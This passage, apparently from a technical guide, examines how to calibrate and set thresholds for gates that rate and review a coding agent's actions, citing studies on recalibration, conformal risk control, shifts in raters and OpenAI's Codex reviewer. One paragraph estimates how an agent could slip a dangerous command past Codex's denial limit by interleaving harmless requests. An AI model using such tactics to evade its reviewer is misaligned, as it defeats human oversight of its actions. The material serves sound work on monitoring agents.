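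Executing an action doesn't settle what counts as harm either. *Lumen-bench* (2026) replayed 16,822 tool-call responses in a sandbox. Of the responses that a judge model had labelled as complying with the request, 74% changed something in the sandbox, as did 98% of those it had labelled as redirecting the request. The paper warns that whether a call changes something doesn't establish whether it is harmful. Reading out a password file, for instance, can do harm without changing anything.

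### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a reliability diagram comparing a language model's stated probabilities of harm for an agent's actions with how often those actions caused harm in real use. There also seems to be no such diagram based on sandbox outcomes, although the twin tasks would make one fairly easy to produce. Half of those tasks are dangerous by design, so a rater calibrated on them would overestimate the risk in ordinary work.

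*CoSel* (2026) compares predicted risk with simulated collisions for a self-driving car planner, which isn't a language model. The planner predicts the chance that a planned path leads to a collision. The study played out 15 test paths for each of 5,962 moments in a driving simulation and counted the contacts with other road users. When the planner used detections from the car and from roadside sensors, paths with a predicted risk of 35% led to contact in 24% of cases, and those with a predicted risk of 75% led to contact in 57%. The planner's 30% limit on predicted risk therefore allowed an actual risk of about 20%.

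The average error was 0.073, almost the same as the invented rater's ECE, and it also hid the most important fault. When the planner relied on the car's own sensors alone, 7.1% of the paths it rated zero risk ended in contact. With roadside sensors and other vehicles' plans added, the figure fell to 2.4%. A gate for a coding agent would let every action rated zero run without review, so only an audit of allowed actions would reveal such errors.

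## Setting a threshold

A gate's threshold should depend on what a review costs and what harm costs. Suppose a review takes one minute of a developer's time and a harmful action takes 25 minutes to repair. If reviewers always catch harm, reviewing any action costs 1. Running it without review costs 25 × p on average, where p is the probability of harm. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

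p > cost of a review / cost of harm = 1/25 = 4%

This rule works only if the stated probabilities are realistic. In the invented data on 10,000 actions, the rater never stated a risk below 5%. If the developer takes the stated risks literally, every action goes to review, at a total cost of 10,000. Without the gate, the 80 harms would cost 2,000, so the gate would cost five times as much as the harm it prevents.

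The observed harm rates lead to a different decision. Of the actions rated 20%, 2% caused harm, compared with 8% of those rated 50%, so the 4% threshold falls between the two groups.

| Actions sent to review | Reviews | Missed harms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | 2,000 |
| Rated 90% | 100 | 48 | 1,300 |
| Rated 50% or more | 300 | 32 | 1,100 |
| Rated 20% or more | 1,000 | 18 | 1,450 |
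| All | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The lowest-cost gate misses 32 of the 80 harms. Catching 14 more would take another 700 reviews, or 50 per harm, and each harm costs only as much as 25 reviews. The developer doesn't need to know the costs exactly. These 300 actions are the right ones to review as long as a harm costs between 12.5 and 50 times as much as a review, because the threshold then stays between 2% and 8%.

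### Unequal losses and imperfect reviewers

Harmful actions usually differ in how much damage they do. If the rater or the developer can estimate the loss from each action in minutes of work, the gate should review an action when its probability of harm times its loss exceeds the minutes a review takes. The table applies this rule to the five example actions, using invented losses.

| Action | Harm rate | Loss if harmful | Expected loss | Threshold for this loss |
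|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a directory | 0% | 0 | 0 | None |
| Deleting a build folder | 1% | 60 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| Installing a package | 4% | 2,000 | 80 | 0.05% |
| Force-pushing to a shared branch | 25% | 25 | 6.25 | 4% |
| Dropping a production table | 90% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 0.002% |

A common threshold of 4% would allow the package installation to run without review. Although the installation is much less likely to do harm than the force-push, it needs review more urgently once the loss it could cause is taken into account.

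If reviewers catch only a share d of harmful actions, a review prevents d × p × 25 of expected harm, and the threshold rises to 1/(25 × d). Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the threshold would be 29%, and only the 100 actions rated 90% would exceed it. Reviewing them would catch about four harms and lower the total cost from 2,000 to about 1,991, so the gate would hardly be worth having.

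The catch rate can also depend on the threshold, because a lower threshold means more prompts, and reviewers may become less attentive, as the testers did. If reviewers caught 17% of harmful actions when they had 100 reviews to do but only 5% when they had 300, they would stop about five harms in the first case and two in the second.

Too many prompts may also lead users to remove the gate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users of OpenAI's Codex switch to a mode without restrictions or write very broad exceptions. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with `python`.

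Rejecting a harmless action has a cost too, since the agent has to find another way to do the job. If this costs b and reviewers wrongly reject a share f of harmless actions, the full rule is to review when

p > (cost of a review + f × b) / (d × cost of harm + f × b)

With perfect detection, b = 5 and f = 5%, the threshold rises from 4% to about 5%.

Some gates block actions without a reviewer. If p is the probability of harm and b is the loss from blocking a harmless action, blocking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × b. This is lower than the expected loss from running the action when p exceeds b / (b + loss from harm). If a perfect review counts as a loss of 1, blocking is better than review when p exceeds 1 − 1/b, which is 80% if b = 5. A gate with all three options would run actions below 4%, send those between 4% and 80% to a person, and block the rest. No group in the invented data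 has a harm rate above 32%, so a gate using those rates would block nothing, even though the rater gave 100 actions a 90% risk.

### Reviewing a fixed share of actions

A team can avoid converting ratings into harm probabilities by reviewing the 3% of actions rated riskiest. In the invented data these are the 300 actions rated 50% or more, so the total cost is again 1,100. The rater only has to rank dangerous actions above harmless ones. Reviewing a fixed share also keeps the number of reviews predictable, which helps if only one person is available to do them.

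The disadvantage is that the number of reviews stays the same when the work becomes more dangerous. Suppose the agent starts a riskier project, and the next 10,000 actions include ten times as many rated 50% and 90%, with the same harm rates as before. A gate that still reviews 300 will let 2,700 of these actions run. They cause 384 harms, which cost 9,600, while reviewing them would have cost 2,700.

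If the work becomes safer instead, so that only 30 actions are rated 50% or more, the gate fills the other 270 places with actions rated 20%. Those reviews cost 270 and prevent about 135 of harm. A probability threshold would adjust the number of reviews in both cases, as long as each rating still corresponded to the same harm rate.

A team with no outcome data yet can sensibly start by reviewing a fixed share of actions. This sets the number of reviews, but the team can't tell whether they are worth doing until it has measured some harm rates.

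### Rating noise and the middle band

Even a well-chosen threshold produces arbitrary decisions for actions close to it. Suppose the developer has converted the ratings into harm probabilities, and repeated ratings of the same action have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With a threshold of 4%, the gate sends an action that averages 3.5% to review in 37% of runs, and an action that averages 4.5% in 63% of runs.

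These errors do little damage on average. If the first action's true probability of harm is 3.5%, an unnecessary review uses 1 unit and prevents 0.875 units of expected harm, for a net loss of 0.125. For an action with a probability of 8%, a missed review causes a net loss of 1 unit, equivalent to four percentage points of harm probability, but noise would cause a miss in only 0.4% of runs. The practical problem is that users can't predict which force-push the gate will stop. Errors do more damage on coarse scales. If the invented rater gives an action 20% instead of 50%, the estimated harm rate falls from 8% to 2%.

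A gate can hold actions near the threshold while it collects more evidence. Rating the action again helps only a little. Averaging five independent ratings would still send the 3.5% action to review in 23% of runs. Looking up a missing fact can help more. Suppose half of all force-pushes go to active branches, where 50% cause harm, and half go to abandoned branches, where none do. Reviewing a force-push takes 1 unit of effort. If the harness first checks for recent commits, which takes 0.1 units, only the pushes to active branches need review, and the average effort per push falls to 0.6 units.

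In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a gate that passes, holds or blocks each proposed action. Its scores come from a small neural network trained on records of agents' work, not from a language model's written ratings. The gate blocks an action if its immediate hazard score reaches one threshold, and holds it if a combined score, which also includes risk built up over earlier steps, reaches another. The combined score is meant to catch actions that are dangerous only in combination, such as deleting a backup and then dropping the table.

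Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from safe runs only. For the hold threshold, they take the highest combined score in each of n safe runs, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the share of safe runs in which they will accept a false alarm. With 99 safe runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th score, and a new safe run of the same kind has about a 5% chance of reaching it. This method, called split-conformal calibration, limits false alarms without using harm rates or costs. It can't show whether an action just above the threshold has a 1% or a 50% chance of doing harm.

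DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe runs on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data. The false-alarm rates published for SafetyDrift are all consistent with a test set of 27 safe runs, in which case 3.7% would be a single false alarm. With the same thresholds, DreamGuard intervened in 9.8% to 29.4% of safe runs on three other benchmarks.

Lin and colleagues also used DreamGuard to check a GPT-5.1 agent's actions on 100 live tasks. The safety rate on the 48 unsafe tasks rose from 18.75% without a guardrail to 72.92% with DreamGuard, while the utility rate on the 52 harmless tasks fell only from 94.23% to 90.38%. The test used α = 0.6, which nominally accepts false alarms in 60% of safe runs, so α poorly predicted how much DreamGuard would interfere with harmless tasks. The main results group holds and blocks together as interventions, so they don't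 show how many held actions could safely have gone ahead.

### How Codex replaced a score with levels

In March 2026, OpenAI added the first version of Codex's separate reviewer, then called the guardian. The original page for this code change is not accessible, but according to a mirrored copy, *Add guardian approval MVP*, the guardian approved an action automatically only if the action's risk score was below 80. The guardian ran on GPT-5.4 if that model was available, and otherwise on whatever model the agent was using. If the review timed out or returned an unreadable answer, Codex refused the action.

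The description doesn't justify the threshold of 80 with a harm rate or an estimate of how bad each kind of error is. If the score was a percentage chance of harm and the gate denied every action at 80 or above, the threshold would make sense only if blocking a harmless action were four times as bad as letting a harmful one run. More likely, 80 was a point on an informal scale. Changing the model made the meaning of 80 even less certain, because models use numeric scales differently and the threshold stayed the same.

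OpenAI's later page *Agent approvals & security* describes a different rule. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed when policy allows them. High-risk actions need sufficient authorization from the user and must not match a rule that forbids them. Critical-risk actions are always denied. Neither this page nor OpenAI's page on auto-review, the guardian's later name, mentions a numerical score or threshold, so OpenAI no longer publishes 80 as the rule. The reviewer could still compute a score internally.

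The date of the change is unclear. A practitioner's article from 10 April, *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), lists a risk level, a level of user authorization, a decision and a rationale, but no score. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, published on the same site a day later, still mentions a score.

The new rule treats risk and authorization separately, so a user's request can permit a high-risk action but not a critical one. However, neither this rule nor OpenHands' default of asking for confirmation at HIGH gives a harm rate for any level.

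Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort, approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval of the 720 actions would have interrupted the user each time.

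In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent did more than the user wanted. Among actions caused by planted instructions, it denied 99.3% of those that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, that rate fell to 90.2%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny, and researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

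If 1% of the 720 reviewed actions are dangerous and the reviewer misses 9.7% of them, about 0.7 dangerous actions get through. A person who caught everything would prevent those harms, but with 717 more interruptions. That would be worthwhile only if each harm were worse than about 1,000 extra reviews. Losing a production table might be that bad, though breaking a branch wouldn't be, so a team could still send commands that drop tables to a person. This rough comparison favors manual approval, since real users also miss harmful actions.

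Codex also limits repeated attempts by interrupting the agent after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in one turn. If each review of a dangerous command independently had a 95% chance of stopping it, an agent with three attempts would get the command through 14% of the time. But any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent that mixed in harmless requests could make up to ten attempts, and at least one would succeed 40% of the time.

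### Keeping costs out of the rater's prompt

A developer might state in the rater's prompt how serious each kind of mistake is and let the model apply the rule. If the prompt describes a mistake as more serious, the model should change its threshold but not its estimate of the probability of harm. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep the two separate when they review code.

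The researchers collected 720 patches for 360 issues in open-source Python projects. For each issue, one patch had passed the project's tests and one had failed. Four reviewers estimated the probability that each patch would fail and decided whether to accept it. In one prompt, the penalty was 1 for either accepting a failing patch or rejecting a good one, so the threshold for rejection was a 50% probability of failure. In the other, the penalty for accepting a failing patch was 10, so the threshold was 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. Both prompts stated the penalties and the threshold, and they were otherwise identical.

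The probabilities changed by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer, but much of this was noise. The researchers checked this on a smaller set of cases by comparing the change between prompts with the change when they repeated the same prompt.

| Reviewer | Change with the new costs | Change on a rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.4 points | 15.4 points | 2.0 points |
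| Grok-4.3 | 9.0 points | 5.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 11.4 points | 4.6 points | 6.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.4 points | 10.5 points | 4.9 points |

The difference was statistically clear for every reviewer except DeepSeek. Worryingly, three of the four reviewers gave lower probabilities of failure when the penalty for accepting a bad patch rose, by 6.8 to 9.6 points on average, while Grok's average hardly moved. This may be partly because the reviewers anchored on the threshold printed in the prompt. When a second model had marked the patch as clear, Mistral gave exactly that threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, but never in the matching cases where the prompt didn't contain the number.

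To see whether this affected decisions, Kudum and colleagues used code to apply the 9.1% threshold to the probabilities from each prompt. The table shows the average cost per issue, where rejecting both patches would cost 1.

| Reviewer | Model's own decision | Probability given with high costs | Probability given with equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
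| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

When the prompt included high costs, every reviewer did worse than a rule that rejects every patch. GPT-5.5 followed the threshold correctly in 96.8% of cases, so most of its loss came from the probabilities it gave. The figures in the last column are better mainly because the code used those probabilities to reject nearly all patches, accepting at most 2.25%.

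The researchers then asked for the probability of failure without mentioning penalties, combined it with a score from another model, and had code decide whether to accept each patch. With equal penalties, this system accepted 57.5% to 67.5% of patches, with a penalty of 0.69 to 0.85 per issue. When the penalty for accepting a bad patch was ten times as high, it accepted none. Removing the penalties from the prompt gives the probability a stable meaning, but a weak rater still isn't good enough to approve patches when mistakes carry a high penalty.

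This experiment changed the costs and the printed threshold together, so it can't show which one affected the probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) never printed the threshold. They asked six small open models for probabilities in 20 areas, such as medicine and finance. They then presented the same evidence in a new conversation, adding costs and a choice of action. When the models answered directly, their probabilities shifted by 16 to 24 points beyond sampling noise. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability stated in the same reply.

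Fine-tuning the models to keep their original estimates reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points. But the prompts added a whole decision problem, not only costs, and all six models had 12 billion parameters or fewer.

The models also tended to overlook missing costs. In a test where Yamin and colleagues sometimes replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were available in only 11% to 43% of direct answers. Code that computes a threshold avoids this problem because the calculation fails if a cost is missing.

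Neither experiment used an agent's tool calls, but both support asking the rater only for the probability of a defined harm and keeping the losses in the gate's code. If a team later decides that a broken branch means losing 50 minutes instead of 25, it can change the threshold from 4% to 2% without changing the prompt or rerating actions.

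## Recalibrating and carrying a threshold to a new domain or model

Recalibration fits a function to past ratings and their outcomes, then uses it to convert a rater's answers into realistic probabilities of harm. The function applies to the actions, agent and rater that produced the data. If any of these changes, the function can become inaccurate while the gate still appears to work normally. Most of the evidence about such changes comes from safety classifiers and from models that judge texts or code, not from ratings of agents' actions.

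### Four ways to convert a rating

Every method needs ratings paired with outcomes. These pairs should come from shadow mode or random audits because of the selective labels problem. The team should also set aside part of the log to test the result.

Binning replaces each rating with the harm rate of all the actions that received it.

Isotonic regression adds the rule that a higher rating may never get a lower probability. A program goes through the groups from lowest to highest rating. Whenever a group has a lower harm rate than the one before it, the program merges the two and uses their combined rate, repeating this until the rates are in order. The groups in the invented log of 10,000 actions are already in order, so isotonic regression gives the same result as binning.

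Platt scaling fits a curve with two parameters. It first converts the stated probability p into log-odds, x = ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes 50% equal to 0. The recalibrated probability is then

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × x)))

A program chooses the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Changing a moves all the probabilities up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. Stated risks of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the harness has to replace them with values such as 0.1% and 99.9%. For a 1 to 10 scale, x can be the rating itself.

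Temperature scaling fixes a at 0 and fits only b, which equals 1/T. It suits token probabilities that are too extreme in both directions, like those Kadavath and colleagues corrected with a temperature of 2.5. But it never changes a rating of 50%, so it can't correct a rater that overstates every risk. The table shows the best fit of each method to the invented log.

| Stated risk | Binning or isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
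|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 1.3% | 8% |
| 50% | 8% | 5.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 32% | 36% | 98% |

Platt scaling (a = −2.86, b = 1.05) comes close to the observed rates and leads to the same decisions at a threshold of 4%. Temperature scaling makes the highest rating even less accurate.

### What goes wrong when harms are few

A log of only 1,000 actions would contain about eight harms. Suppose they are spread as follows.

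| Stated risk | Harms | Binning | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 of 900 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 3 of 70 | 4.3% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0 of 20 | 0% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With a threshold of 4%, binning sends actions rated 20% to review and lets those rated 50% run. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and lets both run. Platt scaling gives the same decisions as the full log, because its curve estimates the risk of actions rated 50% from the harms at every rating. This sample isn't unusual, since 20 actions with a true harm rate of 8% will show no harm 19% of the time.

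Platt scaling also fails when the true relationship doesn't follow its curve, and more data won't help. And if the few harms in a log all have the highest rating, the best fit makes b infinitely large and gives every other rating a probability of zero. A penalty for large values of b prevents this.

Isotonic regression, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive b are monotone, so they can't improve the ranking of actions, though isotonic regression can create ties. None of them could correct Rater A's ordering of the build folder and the force-push in the opening example. Fitting a separate map for each kind of action could, because it takes the kind into account, but each map then needs data on harms from its own kind of action.

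Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, used Platt scaling in a gate that checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. A logistic regression computes the gate's score from nine features of the plan, such as the number of steps, the estimated cost and whether any step is irreversible, so the score isn't a language model's stated rating. On 128 test plans from a synthetic benchmark of 428, Platt scaling cut expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013. Hossain and colleagues call this the lowest error of the three versions, but they report 0.012 for isotonic regression. Their better argument for Platt scaling is that they had only 60 plans to fit it on.

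This is weak evidence about real work. Of the 128 test plans, 103 were unsafe, and all the plans came from nine templates. The stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 491 instead of 428, so some plans may appear in more than one set. The calibration figures are also hard to reconcile with the other results. The score missed 64 unsafe plans when used alone with a threshold of 0.70. Those misses alone would produce a Brier score of at least 0.045, but the reported Brier score is 0.041. Perhaps the two results used different labels or versions of the score.

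The thresholds on the score also made almost no difference to how many unsafe plans the whole system caught, because fixed rules caught most of them. The score mainly helped the system choose between blocking a plan and asking the user, and it changed 35 of these decisions, all correctly.

### When only the base rate changes

Suppose the agent moves to a project where 4% of its actions cause harm instead of 0.8%. Harmful actions still receive each rating in the same proportions as before, and so do harmless ones. A developer can then correct the old probabilities without refitting anything. With odds defined as p / (1 − p), the correction is

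new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

Going from 0.8% to 4% multiplies the odds by 5.17. An old probability of 8% has odds of 0.087, which become 0.449, or 31%.

| Stated risk | Actions before | Harm rate before | Actions after | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 0.2% | 8,782 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 700 | 2% | 734 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 200 | 8% | 258 | 31% |
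| 90% | 100 | 32% | 226 | 71% |

The harm rate among actions rated 20% is now above the 4% threshold. If the gate keeps letting these actions run, it sends 484 actions to review and misses 160 harms, for a total loss of 4,484. If it sends them to review too, the total loss falls to 3,468.

The developer may be able to notice the change before outcomes are known. In the old log, the model rated 40% of harmful actions and 0.69% of harmless ones at 90%. If 2.26% of new actions get that rating, the new base rate is about (2.26 − 0.69) / (40 − 0.69), or 4%. The developer can check this estimate against the other ratings, because the same base rate has to fit the share of actions at every rating.

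This check matters because work can also become more dangerous while the harm rate at each rating stays the same. That happened in the earlier example of a riskier project, where 2,000 of 10,000 actions were rated 50% and 1,000 were rated 90%. The old probabilities were still correct, and a base-rate correction would have made them too high. The share of actions at each rating shows that the correction doesn't fit. If a change in the base rate explained the 1,000 actions rated 90%, the new base rate would be about 24%, but then only about 620 actions would be rated 50%, not 2,000.

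### When the same score means something else

In a new setting, scores can shift for both harmful and harmless actions. A fixed threshold then falls in the wrong place, even though the scores still rank the actions well. *Says Block, Still Acts* found this pattern in Qwen and two other models. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, while the model judged whether to allow or block an action. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, while the model chose an action in the same kind of scenario.

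| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, old threshold | Balanced accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.997 | 0.521 | 0.924 |

Each new threshold was based on just 12 scenarios. A sample like that would be harder to collect from a coding agent's log. If 0.8% of the logged actions are harmful, a team would need to review about 1,500 of them to find 12 harmful ones.

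For written ratings, this result is a reason to test the threshold separately from the ranking, and to try moving the threshold before giving up on a rater. It doesn't show that written ratings keep their ranking in a new setting, because the probes read activations that users of commercial models can't see, and because only the form of the question changed. On kinds of scenario that the probes hadn't been trained on, the best AUROC for each model was between 0.76 and 0.88.

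The same problem occurs when the subject changes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a score computed from a small model's activations on every ordered pair of 20 domains. The AUROC was at least 0.79 for all 380 pairs. But a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of cases in its own domain wrongly flagged a median of 7% in the others, and 26% to 31% in the worst 5% of pairs. Even with Platt scaling, the calibration error was 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 across domains.

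*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) found a similar failure in models that read both images and text and classify content as safe or unsafe. Thresholds set after recalibrating the scores on one benchmark did not carry over to another. The researchers chose thresholds that should wrongly flag 5% of safe items. The actual rate was 5% to 6% on new items from the same benchmark, but on a different benchmark it was 17% to 20%, depending on how they combined the prompts.

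Harmless examples from a new domain are enough to correct a threshold's false-alarm rate there. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found that old thresholds wrongly flagged up to 79% of safe items when the target was 5%. Resetting the threshold to the right quantile of the new domain's safe items met the target every time, but this was partly guaranteed because the researchers tested the threshold on the same items they had used to set it. A new project team could do the same with a few hundred harmless actions. This would limit false alarms but wouldn't show how many harmful actions fall below the threshold. DreamGuard's thresholds, which also come from safe runs only, have the same limitation.

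### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold from past failures without estimating a probability for each rating. The developer sets α, the largest acceptable share of runs that the gate accepts and that then fail. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply the method to an agent's complete runs, which they score by combining the risk scores of the steps:

run score = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × … × (1 − S_T)

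Two steps with scores of 0.2 give a run a score of 0.36. The gate accepts runs that score no more than λ, and the developer chooses the highest λ for which

(1 + past runs that λ would accept and that failed) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of past runs. The extra 1 treats the next run as if it might fail.

If each action in the invented log counts as a run and α is 0.4%, accepting everything rated 20% or less would let through 32 harms, for a result of 33/10,001, or 0.33%. Also accepting actions rated 50% would raise the harms to 48 and the result to 0.49%, which is above α. The gate therefore reviews the same 300 actions as before. The rule is very cautious when the log is small. Even if no accepted action caused harm, the result would be 1/(n + 1), which is at most 0.4% only when n is 249 or more.

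The guarantee depends on two assumptions. Accepting more runs must never reduce the number of accepted failures, which is true by definition here. The past runs and the next one must also be exchangeable, meaning every order of them was equally likely. A new project or a new rater breaks this assumption. If the base rate rises to 4%, as in the example above, the same threshold lets through 160 harms in 10,000 actions, or 1.6%, which is four times the limit. Actions within a run also depend on each other, so Opoku and Banahene treat the whole run as one case.

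The limit applies to accepted failures as a share of all runs, not to the failure rate among accepted runs. The two differed widely in Opoku and Banahene's test with a running agent. The agent, which used no language model, retrieved passages, sometimes called a counting tool, and gave an answer. Halfway through, the researchers made retrieval and tool use much harder. With α at 8%, a fixed threshold on the run score then accepted failures in 22.9% of all tasks. The full method, which gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones, kept that share to 5.5%. But it accepted only 13.6% of the tasks, so about 40% of those it accepted failed.

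The full method also loses its exact guarantee after such a change. Its limit includes an allowance for how different the new runs are, which the developer has to estimate. In a separate test, the median allowance after the change was 0.675, meaning the limit may be exceeded by 67.5 percentage points. An allowance that large is useful as a warning that the old data no longer apply, but it gives little assurance about the gate.

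### When the rater changes

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether a newer version of a model rates much like the older one or more strictly. They used three pairs of open-weight models that scored proposals for machine-learning research. They distinguish changes in the scale's origin, where all scores move together, from changes in the order of the items and from a loss of resolution, where most items get the same score.

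Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding a constant to the scores could not correct the difference. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked only for a list of defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Someone who read its explanations would not have noticed the problem with its scores. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores.

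For all three pairs, changing the version altered which proposals ranked in the top 30% more than a rerun did, by 12, 35 and 14 percentage points respectively. Recalibration corrected little of this. For Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion from old to new scores accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and kept the same threshold, 33% of decisions on a large set of proposals changed. An isotonic conversion fitted on 48 test proposals reduced that to 19%, and some of the remaining changes came from ordinary variation between runs. A newer version isn't reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive MiniMax releases as judges and found no statistically clear improvement in any of nine tests.

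A new version of the agent can also invalidate the old recalibration, even if the rater stays the same. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had models judge whether 35 coding agents' patches fixed 250 software issues, and compared the verdicts with the projects' own tests. The judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a more capable agent. One possible reason is that a stronger agent's mistakes look more like correct work. If the same is true of harmful commands, low-rated commands will be more dangerous after an agent upgrade than before.

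Li also corrected each new agent's results using the judge's error rates on the previous version. This raised the average error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction subtracts the judge's old acceptance rate for failing patches from its overall acceptance rate for the new agent, then divides by the difference between its old acceptance rates for working and failing patches. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the old agent's working patches and 40% of its failing ones. If it accepts 46% of the new agent's failing patches, and half of that agent's patches fail, its overall acceptance rate is 3 points higher than the old error rates would predict. Dividing by 0.4 turns this into a 7.5-point error in the estimated share of working patches. The division also magnifies noise in the estimated rates, so not all of the increase Li measured comes from a real change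 in the judge's errors.

### Releasing a new version

Before replacing a rater, a team can have the old and new versions rate a fixed set of test actions several times. Rating sixty actions three times takes 180 requests per version, and the team can store the old version's ratings for later comparisons. The test actions should have known outcomes and include similar numbers of harmless, moderately risky and dangerous actions, with extra ones near the threshold.

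Zhang and Yang propose rules for reading such a test. If more than half of the items get the same score, the team shouldn't use the new model. If the old and new models agree with each other on the order of the items less than each agrees with itself on a rerun, the team should keep the old model or rate everything again. If only the overall level of the scores has moved and more than 10% of decisions change, recalibration may be enough. Zhang and Yang chose these limits after seeing some of their data, so a team should treat them as starting points. The rule about identical scores works only on a balanced set, because in ordinary work most of a coding agent's actions deserve the same low rating.

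The team then does a parallel run, in which both versions rate live actions but only the old one controls the gate. The run includes actions that nobody thought to put in the test set, and people can examine a random sample of those on which the versions disagree. The team can also use the run to convert the new rater's scores into harm probabilities until outcomes arrive. For example, if the old rater's recalibrated ratings give an average harm probability of 5% for actions that the new rater scores 6, the team can treat a score of 6 as a 5% chance of harm. This copies the old rater's mistakes, but the team doesn't have to wait for new harms to occur.

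Once the window for observing harm has closed, the team can refit the conversion. With fewer than about ten harms, it is safer to adjust only the parameter a in Platt scaling, so that the predicted number of harms matches the observed number. A few dozen harms can be enough to fit both a and b, while binning and isotonic regression need about a few dozen near the threshold alone. These numbers are rules of thumb. The threshold stays at 4%, but a different rating may now correspond to it.

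Several events should lead to another check:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| New rater model or version, including a fallback like the one in Codex's first reviewer | Test actions, parallel run and refit |
| Edited prompt, scale or evidence shown to the rater | Test actions, parallel run and refit |
| New version of the acting agent | Ratings and outcomes of its own actions |
| New project, tool or permission | Base rate and a random audit of allowed actions |
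| Unusual change in the share of actions at any rating | Base rate first, then the rater |

The fixed test actions can't show the effect of a new agent because, as Li points out, ratings of old outputs depend only on the rater. If possible, the team should replace the agent and the rater at different times, or it won't be able to tell which one caused a shift in the ratings.

A rise in actual harm is another trigger. In the invented log, the 9,700 actions that run without review should cause about 32 harms. If nothing has changed, 44 or more would occur about 2.5% of the time. But a team that runs this check weekly for a year has roughly a 73% chance of at least one false alarm.

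ToolChain-CRC includes an alarm for repeated checks. After each step or run, the harness multiplies a running score by a factor that is above 1 when the observed risk is well over the limit and below 1 otherwise. The factors are set so that the score isn't expected to grow while the risk stays acceptable. If the alarm is set to sound when the score reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often the team checks.
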